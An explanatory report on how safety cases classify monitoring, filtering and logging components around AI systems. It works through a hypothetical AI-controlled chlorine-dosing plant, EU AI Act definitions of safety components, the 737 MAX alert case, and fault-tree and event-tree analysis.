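# Classifying monitoring, filtering and logging components in AI safety cases by hazard role

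## Safety cases, hazards and the status of components

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, and some developers of advanced AI have begun to write them too. The writer must decide which parts of the system the argument depends on. This is usually clear for a pressure relief valve, but less clear for three kinds of component that often surround a deployed AI system. Monitors observe behaviour and raise an alert or trigger a response. Filters block or alter inputs, outputs or commands before they take effect. Logs store a record of what the system received, produced and did. A safety argument can fail without logs or monitors, even though a log prevents nothing by itself and many monitors prevent nothing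 until a person reacts.

### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives set out what counts as safe enough. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that, if true, together imply that the system meets the objectives. The evidence (test results, evaluations, reports by outside experts) supports the claims. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the system and which protections are in place. The developer has to argue against a presumption that the system is unsafe. Someone else then reviews the case, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether the system may run.

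Their sketch of a safety case for a general-purpose AI model shows why it can be hard to tell a monitor's status from a design. The objective is a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried. The scope includes an AI assistant that watches activity and flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. None of the evidence they list tests that assistant, which is consistent because the argument would still hold if the assistant never flagged anything. If a later model were capable enough, and the developer argued instead that staff would catch misuse in time, the same assistant would have a different status. Much of the argument would then depend on it, and the developer would need to know how often it misses misuse and how quickly staff respond.

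### Where the practice came from

Safety cases began in British nuclear licensing. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, traces them to the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which requires every nuclear plant to hold a licence; a standard condition of the licence is an adequate safety case. Chemical plants followed after two disasters. An explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people on the site in 1974, and the Seveso accident in Italy in 1976 led to a European directive. Britain put the directive into effect in 1984 by making manufacturers write safety reports on their major hazards. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the disaster made 106 recommendations. Thompson and Taylor (2018) recount in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* that the first was to require operators to submit a safety case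 for each installation.

Before this, regulators mostly relied on fixed design rules. One British regulation of 1965 forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected every safety device on it. With such rules, the regulator decided what needed checking. Safety case regimes leave that decision to the operator, which creates the classification problem. Wilkinson lists identifying the "safety critical aspects" of an installation, managerial as well as technical, among the features common to all the British regimes.

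It is harder to establish whether safety cases reduce accidents. Wilkinson, an offshore safety official who supports the method, cites a 1995 Aberdeen University study that found a positive effect offshore. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think the method is effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way and critics see a risk of false assurance.

Safety cases reached AI by two routes. First, AI developers borrowed the idea directly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety policies, and how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research programme in 2024. Adoption was uneven at the end of 2025. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that several leading developers referred to safety cases,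 while specialists still disputed whether the method suits general-purpose AI. The other route is through industries such as car-making and healthcare, which already had safety cases and are now extending them to products that contain AI.

Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers start their safety cases too late. Developers typically wait until a model is finished and then argue that tests found nothing wrong with it, whereas engineers in other fields build the argument from early design through to retirement. The objection matters especially for monitors and filters. If developers first consider a monitor's role just before deployment, the monitor already exists, and giving it its own sensor or computer has become expensive.

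### Hazards, hazard chains and safeguards

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. For example, someone leaves a pan of oil heating while they answer the phone in another room, and the oil gets so hot that it is close to catching fire. The hob's temperature cut-out has stuck, and the smoke alarm in the hall has a flat battery. The oil ignites, the curtains catch fire, and the person is burned when they come back to deal with it. This sequence of events and failed safeguards, from the first cause to the harm, is called a hazard chain.

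A safeguard is anything that people rely on to break a hazard chain or limit the harm. The cut-out and the alarm are both safeguards, even though the alarm, unlike the cut-out, needs someone to hear it and turn off the hob. A neighbour who happens to smell smoke might also break the chain, but is not a safeguard because nobody was relying on them to do so.

Engineers do not all use "hazard" this way. The *Glossary of terms* for the draft 2026 safety principles of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) traces a hazard to an intrinsic property of a thing, so the oil would be hazardous even in the bottle. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call a hazard a situation that could give rise to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dosage rate. The second usage is more helpful for classifying components, because an engineer can ask which parts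 would prevent, detect or stop a wrong dosage rate. It also ties the hazard to a setting, since a language model has no dosage rate until someone connects it to a pump.

### Monitors, filters and logs at work

A hypothetical water works illustrates the three kinds of component. It supplies drinking water to 40,000 people, and an AI agent sets the chlorine dose every five minutes, normally at about 1 milligram per litre. Too much chlorine could make customers ill, and too little would let microbes through. Water takes 40 minutes to travel from the dosing point to the first customer.

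The filter sits between the agent and the dosing pump and refuses any command above 3 milligrams per litre. If the event is a wrong dose entering the water, the filter acts before the event, but it has no lower limit and so does not prevent underdosing. The monitor is a separate program that reads a chlorine sensor just after the dosing point and alerts the duty operator when the reading is too high or too low. It acts during the event, when badly dosed water is in the pipe but has not reached anyone, and the operator has less than 40 minutes to respond. The log stores every reading, command and alert. Engineers ordinarily use it after the event to find out what went wrong, but a log that feeds a live monitor is in use much earlier.

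Bengio and colleagues list hardware, inputs, internal computations, written reasoning and outputs as points where developers can monitor an AI system. When developers detect a problem, they can record it, filter or modify the content, flag it, or trigger a failsafe or a human override. Some developers also make the user confirm an agent's plan, which moves human oversight from during the plan's execution to before it.

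A component's name is a poor guide to what it does. A product sold as a monitor may only display information, or it may shut off a pump. ONR distinguishes an "alarm", which gives an indication to personnel, from a "protection system", which senses an abnormal condition and automatically starts the corrective action. The components also have different weaknesses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse but vulnerable to some attacks. Human oversight is limited by how quickly people can make decisions and by automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

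### "Safety-related" and "safety-critical"

Engineers commonly label components that matter to safety "safety-critical" or "safety-related", but the meanings of these labels differ between industries. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment, assigns them by the severity of the accident an item relates to. An item is "safety-critical" if that accident could kill, permanently disable, put at least three people in hospital, or cost $1 million or more, with further thresholds for environmental damage. It is "safety-related" if the worst outcome is milder, such as an injury that causes someone to miss a day or more of work. The standard calls items in either category "safety-significant".

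ONR sorts by what a system is for. A "safety-related system" has an ordinary operational job and also provides a safety benefit, while a "safety system" has no job except safety. Severity does not enter into it. Suppose a gross overdose at the water works could put several customers in hospital, and carry ONR's terms over from radiation to chlorine:

| Component | Department of Defense | ONR |
| --- | --- | --- |
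| AI agent that sets the dose | safety-critical | safety-related |
| Filter on dose commands | safety-critical | safety system |

A reader trained on the American standard would wrongly take "safety-related" to mean that the agent can do only minor harm. Usage is not settled even within the nuclear industry, where Baroni (2022) examined inconsistent use of "safety related" and "important to safety". European law separately defines another term, "safety component". An author who uses any of these terms should name the standard it comes from. "Safety status" is a more neutral phrase for the decision about whether the case relies on the component, which therefore needs special treatment.

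### What safety status changes

A component's status matters because it determines the work that follows. Wilkinson describes the basic instrument, a performance standard, as a statement of what an item of equipment, a person or a procedure must achieve. The installation's operator uses it to manage the hazard for the life of the installation. For the monitor at the water works, the standard might be an alert within two minutes of a reading above 3 milligrams per litre. For the duty operator, it might be a closed valve within fifteen minutes of the alert. If the monitor has safety status, the duty operator's response needs a standard too.

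Testing goes deeper. The Department of Defense speaks of a "level of rigor", the depth and breadth of analysis and checking that gives enough confidence in a piece of software, and McDermid and colleagues note that rigour generally rises with the consequences of failure. For an ordinary filter, an engineer might send one command for 10 milligrams per litre and watch the filter refuse it. For a filter with safety status, the engineer would also send commands in the wrong units, malformed commands, and commands that arrive while the filter is restarting. (Software fails through faults in its design rather than through wear, which limits what any number of such tests can prove.)

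A component's status also requires it to be independent of other parts. Suppose the monitor reads the same chlorine sensor as the agent, and the sensor sticks slightly below the normal level. The agent will keep raising the dose, but the monitor won't alert the operator because the stuck reading is within its alert limits. McDermid and colleagues say the people who check the work should also be independent, and more so as the potential harm grows.

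Changes need approval, so an engineer at the water works who was tired of needless refusals could no longer raise the filter's limit without a review. This requirement can have strong legal backing. Under the British regimes that Wilkinson describes, it is an offence to operate an installation in a way that departs from the safety case the regulator accepted.

Last, somebody has to decide whether the system may run while the component is down. ONR's nearest term is "operating rule", which covers any limit or condition that the safety case defines as necessary for safety. The works might adopt a rule that it switches from the agent to a fixed dose whenever the filter stops. Another rule might let the agent continue for four hours without the monitor, provided the operator reads the sensor by hand every ten minutes. Without safety status, neither component would have such a rule, and the agent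 would keep running when either one failed.

### Two ways to get it wrong

An author can give a component too low a status. Suppose the team at the water works built the monitor as a convenience for engineers, and its alerts go to a mailbox. Nobody tests it, because it is classified as a dashboard. Yet the safety case assumes that the operator will step in within 40 minutes, which is possible only if an alert arrives. Wilkinson describes a similar oversight on a 1970s oil platform to which an extra pipeline had later been added. Nobody realised until the safety case was being prepared that long stretches of pressure relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and the modifications cost some £6 million. That safeguard was missing rather than untested, but the cause was much the same, since nobody had asked until then what would follow if that part failed.

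The opposite error is to give every component a high status. Wilkinson sees little to gain from performance standards for components that contribute little to reducing risk. Wilkinson also reports that early safety cases for some older nuclear installations could run to thousands of documents, and that this excess detail made them less useful to the operators' own staff. With 300 hours to test 60 software components, the water works can give each one five hours if it treats them equally. If only six matter to safety, it could give each of those fifty hours instead.

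Giving a component too high a status is noticeable at once because it adds cost and delay, while too low a status can go unnoticed until someone needs the safeguard. "When in doubt, classify high" is therefore a sensible rule for a single doubtful component. Applying it to all sixty defeats its purpose, because the filter then gets five hours of testing instead of fifty, and its label wrongly suggests that it has been tested properly.

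## Two tests for safety status: intended purpose and consequence of failure

An author can use either of two tests to decide whether a component has safety status. Under the intended-purpose test, a component has safety status if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce harm. The author applies this test mostly by reading the maker's documents. Under the failure-consequence test, a component has safety status if its failure would endanger people or property. To apply this test, the author works out what would happen if the component stopped or gave a wrong output in the place where it runs.

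The two tests usually give the same answer. A pressure relief valve is meant to prevent explosions, and a boiler without a working one may explode. The answers differ for components that do an ordinary job on dangerous equipment, and for protective components that have nothing to protect against in a particular setting. Suppose the supplier of the agent at the water works sells it as a way to spend less on chlorine, and the supplier of the monitor sells it as a dashboard. The language model inside the agent also came with a filter that blocks instructions for making weapons. At the works the agent only sends numbers to a pump, so this second filter has nothing to block.

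| Component | Maker's stated purpose | Status by purpose | If it fails at the works | Status by consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | Cut chlorine costs | No | It may command a harmful dose | Yes |
| Filter on dose commands | Refuse excessive doses | Yes | A harmful command may reach the pump | Yes |
| Monitor | Display readings | No | The operator may never hear of a wrong dose | Yes |
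| Weapons filter | Prevent misuse | Yes | The dose stays the same | No |

For a safeguard, the useful question in the failure-consequence test is what happens if it fails on a demand, which is an occasion when the safeguard is needed. A command for 10 milligrams per litre, for example, is a demand on the dose filter. If the filter stopped tonight while the agent was behaving normally, nobody would be hurt, so an author who asks whether its failure would cause harm by itself will answer no. The author will give the same answer for nearly every safeguard in the plant.

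### The EU AI Act since July 2026

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that places heavy duties on "high-risk" AI systems, combines the two tests in one definition. Under Article 3(14), a component of a product or of an AI system is a "safety component" if it fulfils a "safety function" or if its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The original law did not define "safety function", so a reader could take it to cover anything that in fact kept people safe, whatever its maker intended.

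The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, rules out that reading. Under its definition, a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. According to recital 7, in the explanatory preamble, the provider (roughly, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) determines that purpose. Being part of a regulated product does not by itself give a system a safety function. Legislators changed the old wording, the recital explains, because it was too unclear for providers to apply and risked spreading the high-risk label further than the risks justified.

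The amendment kept the second condition and added two paragraphs to Article 6 that determine what happens when the two tests give different results. Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of functions such as convenience, automation, service efficiency and quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any AI system whose failure or malfunctioning "would endanger health and safety". The dosing agent is therefore a safety component if its malfunction would endanger the people who drink the water, even if its supplier always describes it as a cost-saving tool.

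Article 3(14) mentions property, but Article 6(1b) does not. This matters for an AI system that controls the humidity of a warehouse purely for convenience, and whose failure would ruin the stock without hurting anyone. The system fits the failure condition in Article 3(14), but Article 6(1a) may exclude it, and Article 6(1b) does not clearly reverse that exclusion. A court might read "health and safety" as including the safety of property, since Article 3(14) uses the phrase that way, but a safety case that covers damage to property should not depend on that reading.

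### How the Commission reads the definition

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, seven weeks before the amendment was adopted. The guidelines already define a safety function in almost the same words as recital 7. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed in July, but the Commission had still not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to Legal 500's legal briefing of that date, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

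In the draft, the European Commission calls the safety-function condition "intent based" and the failure condition "consequences and risk based". It rates the provider's control over the outcome as high under the first and lower under the second. A reviewer looks at instructions for use, technical documentation and promotional material to establish the intended purpose, but needs the system's architecture and an analysis of its failure modes and their effects to establish the consequences of failure.

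The draft's clearest example of the two tests giving different results is an AI system that optimises combustion in household gas appliances. Its purpose is to save energy, which is not a safety function. But if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire, the optimiser is a safety component. An AI system that schedules heating around a household's habits also exists to save energy, but it is not a safety component if the worst it can do is leave the house cold or raise the bill. The two systems are classified differently because of what each can do to the appliance, which cannot be learned from the provider's description of its purpose. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to lift doors, lane assistance in cars and farm machines that spray chemicals.

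How the test applies to monitors and filters depends largely on what counts as failure. The European Commission's draft includes false negatives, false positives, loss of availability, performance drift and late outputs. Endangerment includes letting a product remain in an unsafe state or blocking a protective response. A monitor that runs without a fault but misses an overdose has therefore failed in the relevant sense. The draft is less clear about how likely the danger must be. One paragraph requires only that a failure "could" endanger someone, while the next requires more than a theoretical possibility but gives no figure.

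A provider's freedom to define the purpose also has limits. The European Commission would look at all of the provider's materials together, so excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help if the examples and advertising promote them. This limit applies to a supplier who sells the monitor as protection against overdoses and disclaims that use in the small print, but not to one who consistently calls the monitor a dashboard. In the second case, the water works may take on the provider's duties itself. Article 25 of the Act can impose those duties on someone who changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A works that buys an AI-based dashboard and then relies on its alerts in a safety case has arguably made such a change.

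The European Commission also counts supervising another system that performs a safety function as a safety function. A program that checks every minute whether the dose filter is running would qualify, although it never handles a dose command. This is sensible, because a filter that stops unnoticed is much more dangerous than one that stops and sets off an alarm. Read literally, though, the rule would also cover a second program that supervises the first, a third that supervises the second, and so on. The failure-consequence test limits this chain. If staff at the works would notice within the hour anyway that the checking program had stopped, a second program to supervise it adds little.

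A component's legal category and its safety status in a safety case are still different things. A safety component in a product is high-risk only if the product falls under certain EU laws and needs a third-party conformity assessment. A safety component in infrastructure is high-risk, on the European Commission's reading, only if the national government has formally identified the operator as critical. The high-risk rules apply to infrastructure from December 2027 and to regulated products from August 2028. The Act covers only AI systems, and the dose filter is probably not one because it compares a number with a fixed limit. It would still be one of the most important safeguards in the water works' safety case.

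### The critical-infrastructure examples

The draft interprets "safety component" more narrowly in its separate chapter on digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission would treat an AI system in these sectors as a safety component "only if" it performs one of six functions: detecting dangerous situations, detecting a need for maintenance where neglect could directly lead to harm, preventing harm, limiting harm, mitigating the consequences of harm, or controlling or supervising another safety system. Systems that merely inform, support or optimise do not count. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), describes the result as a narrow gateway.

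This list omits the failure condition. An AI system with no safety function would seem to fall outside it even if its malfunction could injure thousands of people. That is hard to reconcile with Article 6(1b) as adopted, which has no exception for infrastructure. It is also odd, given that these sectors are regulated because a failure could endanger life and health on a large scale.

An AI system that serves as a pressure sensor in a water network counts as a safety component. The European Commission gives little reasoning beyond the definition and recital 55 of the Act, which mentions water-pressure monitoring. However, the sensor fits the function of detecting dangerous situations. It doesn't operate any valves, and its readings are useful only if a person or another machine acts on them.

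An AI system that watches an electricity grid for signs of an impending outage and warns the control centre does not count. An operator who receives the warning can switch loads to prevent the outage. The European Commission gives three reasons for excluding the detector:

- It is one precaution among several and is not essential to safe operation.
- It does not act by itself and only adds to the operator's options.
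- A false warning would not cause an outage.

The point about false warnings is true but covers only one of the two ways a detector can fail. It can also fail to warn of a real emergency, which the same draft lists as a failure in its chapter on products. A missed warning can be serious. In August 2003, alarm software used by grid operators in Ohio stopped working without their knowledge before a large blackout.

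A detector can have safety status even if a person has to act on its output. The pressure sensor doesn't act by itself either. The European Commission's draft also includes an AI system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability and shutdown. A few lines later, it excludes one that detects anomalies so that an operator can check them. The two examples are worded so similarly that a provider could probably describe one product either way. The draft's general rule is that human involvement doesn't affect whether an AI system's purpose falls within a listed use.

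People writing safety cases are likely to often meet the more tempting claim that the detector is inessential because other precautions exist. In the draft's general version of this claim, a reviewer should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. Suppose the water works has three ways to notice an overdose: the monitor, a second alarm near the first customer, and a manual test by staff. Each misses one overdose in ten, independently of the others, so all three miss the same overdose one time in 1,000. A reviewer can truthfully say that the works could manage without any one of the three, because the other two would together miss only one overdose in 100.

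The problem arises when the reviewer says this about all three safeguards. Each statement is true as long as the other two safeguards keep working, but now none of the three has safety status, so nobody has to test or maintain them. If neglect lets each one decline until it misses half of all overdoses, one in eight will get past all three, 125 times as many as before.

Other safeguards can therefore justify excluding a component only if they keep their own safety status and protect against the same hazard. The dose filter can't replace the monitor during an underdose because it has no lower limit. One of the draft's gas examples comes closer to meeting these conditions. The European Commission excludes a tool that predicts when a pipeline needs maintenance, on the ground that the existing safety systems still operate independently. Unlike the justification "one measure among several", this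 one refers to existing systems, so a reviewer can ask for their names and check them.

The European Commission doesn't apply the redundancy argument consistently. An AI system that detects overweight objects on weak bridges counts as a safety component, although the draft describes it as "additional" and unnecessary for managing the bridge. The Commission compares the system to an emergency button and reasons that if it failed, people could be on the bridge when it collapsed. This applies the failure-consequence test on the assumption that the system fails when it is needed. The same assumption might well have produced a different answer for the grid detector.

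The draft is defensible. High-risk status brings expensive legal duties, and imposing them on every helpful warning light would discourage operators from fitting such lights. Some of the excluded systems also protect continuity of supply more than they protect people. But someone writing a safety case is deciding what to test and maintain, and can set a lower threshold than a legislator would.

The last exclusion covers components used solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission bases it on recital 55, which separates cybersecurity components from safety components, and says that an AI system without a direct safety role cannot qualify. The examples include decoy systems that attract attackers and software that monitors a grid's communication networks for intruders. However, cameras, radar and drone controls that keep intruders away from the physical site do count as safety components.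 Outside critical infrastructure, a cybersecurity component in a regulated product can be a safety component if its failure could endanger people.

At the water works, a program that blocks outsiders from the dosing controls would fall under the exclusion if it were an AI system. If the program fails, an intruder could order an overdose. An overdose is just as dangerous to the people drinking the water whether an intruder or a faulty agent orders it, so a safety case that covers overdosing from any cause has to include the program.

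### The British offshore definition

In Britain, the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* use both tests to define "safety and environmental-critical elements". A part of an installation or its plant, including a computer program, belongs to this class if its failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or if "a purpose" of the part is to prevent a major accident or limit its effects.

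Like the EU definition, this one requires a component to meet only one of two conditions, but each condition is worded more broadly. Protection can be just one of the component's purposes, and the provider has no special authority to say what those purposes are. The failure condition covers components whose failure would contribute to an accident without being enough to cause it. The word "substantially" leaves room for judgement in borderline cases.

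Under the definition, redundancy does not exclude a component. One fire detector on a platform with forty others still has the purpose of limiting the effects of a fire, so it belongs to the class. The grid incident detector would also belong if it were a gas detector on an oil platform, warning a control room that could then shut down a pump. It would belong even though it only informs the operator, and even if there were other detectors.

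*Revised UK Offshore Regulations*, a note from the marine contractors' trade association IMCA, explains that the rules already required independent verification of safety-critical equipment and that the 2015 changes extended this to environmentally critical equipment. A broad definition therefore costs money, because more equipment must be verified. The offshore approach is to include a component in the class first and then decide how well it must perform, whereas the infrastructure chapter of the EU draft treats a component's limited contribution as a reason to exclude it.

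### The 737 MAX "AOA Disagree" alert

Boeing examined the loss of a cockpit alert on its 737 MAX and decided that it did not affect safety, but accident investigators later listed that loss among the contributing factors. An aircraft's angle of attack (AOA) is the angle between its wing and the oncoming air. The 737 MAX has an AOA sensor on each side of its nose, and the pilots see the "AOA Disagree" alert when the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds.

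Boeing meant the alert to be standard on every MAX, but the display software linked it to an optional angle-of-attack indicator, so it worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought the indicator. Boeing engineers discovered this in 2017, a few months after the first deliveries. An internal review concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety, and Boeing left the correction for a later software update. Boeing told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) only after Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A second review that December reached the same conclusion.

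In a May 2019 statement, Boeing said that neither the indicator nor the alert was necessary for safe operation. It said that they provided supplemental information and had never been considered safety features on commercial jets. It argued that the pilots' other displays already gave them everything they needed to fly the aircraft. The FAA also judged the missing alert to be a low risk, but pointed out that Boeing had to deliver the alert in working order once it was part of the approved design.

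Indonesia's accident investigators took a wider view in their final report of October 2019. The day before the crash, mechanics had fitted a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees wrong. On the flight that followed, the crew struggled with several warnings and reported disagreements in airspeed and altitude. Mechanics responded by working on the air-pressure lines and an electrical connector, but left the faulty sensor in place. The investigators concluded that because the alert never appeared, the crew could not report it and the mechanics could not use it to find the faulty sensor. They listed this among nine contributing factors.

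The investigators did not conclude that a working alert would have prevented the crash. They defined a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Much of their report concerns MCAS, flight-control software that relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Ethiopian investigators also listed the missing alert as a contributing factor in their 2022 report on the second MAX crash, which killed 157 people in March 2019. The sensor reading in that accident went wrong shortly after take-off, so the alert could have helped only the pilots, who already had several other warnings.

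The alert fails the intended-purpose test by Boeing's own description. Boeing had also concluded that nothing serious would happen without it. Its published reasoning concerned what pilots need in flight, but the Lion Air investigators found that the alert might have been useful to a mechanic on the ground. Boeing's argument was also much like the one about the grid detector, which treated a warning as supplementary because people have other information. The FAA made a working alert a condition of the MAX's return to service in 2020.

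### Using both tests

Two reviewers who apply the intended-purpose test to the same manual will usually agree on a component's safety status, and a supplier can know that status before selling anything. The test is also quick. If reading the documents takes fifteen minutes per component, the team at the water works can classify all 60 of its software components in fifteen hours. A proper failure analysis might take four hours per component, or 240 hours in total, which would use up most of the team's 300 testing hours.

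The purpose test's weakness is that its result depends on how someone chose to describe the component. A supplier can call a safeguard a convenience to avoid testing, or call a convenience a safety feature to impress customers. The failure-consequence test is harder to evade, because the component's effect on the chlorine doesn't depend on the supplier's description. But the test takes skill and knowledge of the site, and as Boeing's reviews show, it can still give the wrong answer if the analysts leave out someone who uses the component's output.

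An author can avoid much of the work by applying the purpose test first and using it only to include components. Anything meant to prevent an overdose or underdose then gets safety status without further analysis. The purpose has to relate to a hazard in the case, so the weapons filter does not qualify under this test. It should also be the component's purpose at the works. If, according to the safety case, the operator will respond to the monitor's alerts, the monitor has a protective purpose there, whatever its supplier calls it.

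No component should lose safety status on the purpose test alone, since that test identifies only the safeguards that somebody already knew they were relying on. Most of the remaining components can be eliminated by asking whether they can change the dose, whether they can stop a safeguard from working, and whether anyone, including maintenance staff, uses their output to decide if something is wrong. The program that prints the monthly invoices does none of these, so it needs no further analysis. The agent needs further analysis because it can change the dose, even though its supplier says that it only saves money.

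Passing either test establishes that a component has safety status but gives little indication of how much work it deserves. American nuclear regulators now allow a component's formal safety label to differ from its measured importance to risk. The dose filter and the third of three overdose alarms can both have safety status without both receiving fifty hours of testing.

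## Tracing each component's place in the hazard chain

The result of the failure-consequence test depends on what else stands between a component's failure and the harm. The analysis works best if the analyst first names the harms, then names the hazards that could lead to them, and then draws the chains that run through each hazard. The analyst can then ask what follows if each component is absent, wrong, late or triggered needlessly. The answers give the component's hazard role, which is what it does in a hazard chain.

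Feakins and colleagues point out that safety engineers always begin with the system's setting and its hazards. A team that instead works through its existing list of components will find ways for them to fail, but it can easily overlook a hazard that none of them protects against.

### Harms, hazards and two chains

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, give rules for wording hazards. Because a hazard is a state of the whole system, its wording should not mention any component. "The dose filter fails" breaks this rule because it describes one possible cause of a hazard. An analyst who starts from it has already decided that the filter matters, and is less likely to find wrong doses with other causes. Leveson and Thomas also advise against the word "unsafe" because it hides the condition that the author needs to state.

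At the water works, the harm is that customers fall ill. Two hazards could lead to it: the works sends out water with more than 3 milligrams of chlorine per litre, or with less than 0.2. Inverting these hazards gives the constraint that the dose must stay between 0.2 and 3. Leveson and Thomas add constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway. Here, the works must detect the wrong dose and stop the water before it reaches a customer. Monitors usually enter an analysis at this point, so an author who writes only the constraint on the dose may leave them out.

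The next step is to draw the chains. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says that a well-formed scenario names the initiating hazard or threat, the conditions it needs, the events that follow in causal order (including human actions), the points where safeguards may work or fail, and the final harm. The paper finds that published AI risk scenarios seldom cover the whole path from hazard to harm.

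The water works has two chains. All the numbers in them are invented.

In Chain A, the agent sends ten gross overdose commands a year, such as 10 milligrams per litre. The dose filter misses 5% of them, perhaps because they arrive in an unexpected unit. A limiter hard-wired into the pump also caps the flow of chlorine, regardless of the command. It fails on 1% of the commands that get past the filter. When it fails, the overdose enters the water, and the monitor and the duty operator have 40 minutes to catch it.

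In Chain B, the dose drifts slowly downwards until the water contains too little chlorine. Such a drift begins once in ten years on average. The filter and the limiter restrict only high doses, so they allow every command along the way. Only the monitor and the operator can catch the drift.

The monitor and operator together miss 10% of wrong doses, either because the monitor raises no alert or because the operator doesn't act in time. The wiring diagram would also show that the monitor gets the chlorine sensor's readings through the log, which is unavailable 2% of the time.

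A real works would have to measure these figures in place. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, shows that a component's own score can be a poor guide to its effect in a chain. The best guardrail (a check on the agent's actions before they take effect) judged 79.9% of single actions correctly, but did substantially worse on actions taken from full tasks with added hazards. Without a guardrail, the agent finished 37.8% of those tasks unsafely, and adding the best one reduced that share only modestly. A supplier's figure for the dose filter might be just as poor a guide to how the filter handles this agent's commands.

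### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the two basic gates that connect the events. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, so a plant loses all its on-site direct-current power only if both diesel generators and the battery fail. The output of an OR gate occurs if any one of its inputs does. For example, a valve may be shut because the hardware failed, someone left it shut, or someone is testing it.

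If the inputs are independent, the probability of an AND gate's output is the product of the inputs' probabilities. For an OR gate, it is one minus the probability that none of the inputs occurs. Independence is a strong assumption, and Vesely and colleagues require the analyst to adjust the tree wherever one failure changes the chance of another.

Take "nobody stops the badly dosed water in time" as a top event. It has an OR gate beneath it, because either an unavailable log or a miss by the monitor and operator is enough:

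1 − (0.98 × 0.90) = 0.118

Detection therefore fails 11.8% of the time. (Simply adding 2% and 10% would count the occasions when both go wrong twice.)

A larger tree can have "customers receive badly dosed water" at the top, with an OR gate joining the two chains. From this tree an analyst can read off the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that cause the top event. There are four:

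- overdose command, filter miss, limiter failure, log unavailable
- overdose command, filter miss, limiter failure, miss by monitor or operator
- slow drift, log unavailable
- slow drift, miss by monitor or operator

The log is in two of them, one from each chain. It is part of both chains because the monitor gets its readings from the log and can't respond to a reading it never receives. The log doesn't block commands or close valves, and nobody at the works would have listed it as protection against overdosing.

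That finding doesn't depend on the invented numbers. Vesely and colleagues stress that a fault tree is a qualitative model, which analysts can also evaluate quantitatively if they have the numbers. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts, though, that an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

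A fault tree covers only the faults that contribute to its top event and that the analyst finds credible, which limits its use for filters. Suppose the works draws a tree for overdosing alone. A filter that wrongly refuses normal commands can't cause an overdose, so the tree will omit that fault, even if it could lead to underdosing.

Analysts also tend to look for broken parts, and Vesely and colleagues warn that a fault need not involve one. In their example from the American Civil War, General Beauregard sent an officer an order and then two amended versions, each with a different messenger. All three messengers arrived, but in the wrong sequence, and this affected the battle. Similarly, if a log delivers correct readings to a monitor in the wrong sequence, a falling chlorine level may look steady.

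### Event trees

An event tree runs the other way. It starts from one initiating event and goes forward in time, branching at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. Touzet and colleagues note that analysts often combine the two methods, using a fault tree to find how often each safeguard in the event tree fails. The 11.8% for detection can be used in this way:

| Chain | Safeguard | Demands a year | Stopped | Passed on |
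| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Dose filter | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| A | Pump limiter | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| A | Monitor with operator | 0.005 | 0.00441 | 0.00059 |
| B | Monitor with operator | 0.1 | 0.0882 | 0.0118 |

Both chains end at the monitor, so a single line gives the yearly rate of harm:

(10 × 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.1) × 0.118 ≈ 0.0124

This rate is roughly one harmful event in 80 years. The slow drift accounts for about 95% of it, even though gross overdose commands are a hundred times more common.

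The column of demands is the most useful thing an event tree adds for someone classifying components. The filter has real work to do ten times a year, so staff will soon find out if it is bad at it. The monitor faces a real wrong dose about once in ten years. It could be useless for most of that time without anyone learning so from experience. (Importance measures, which put a number on how much the total risk depends on one component, start from the same calculation.)

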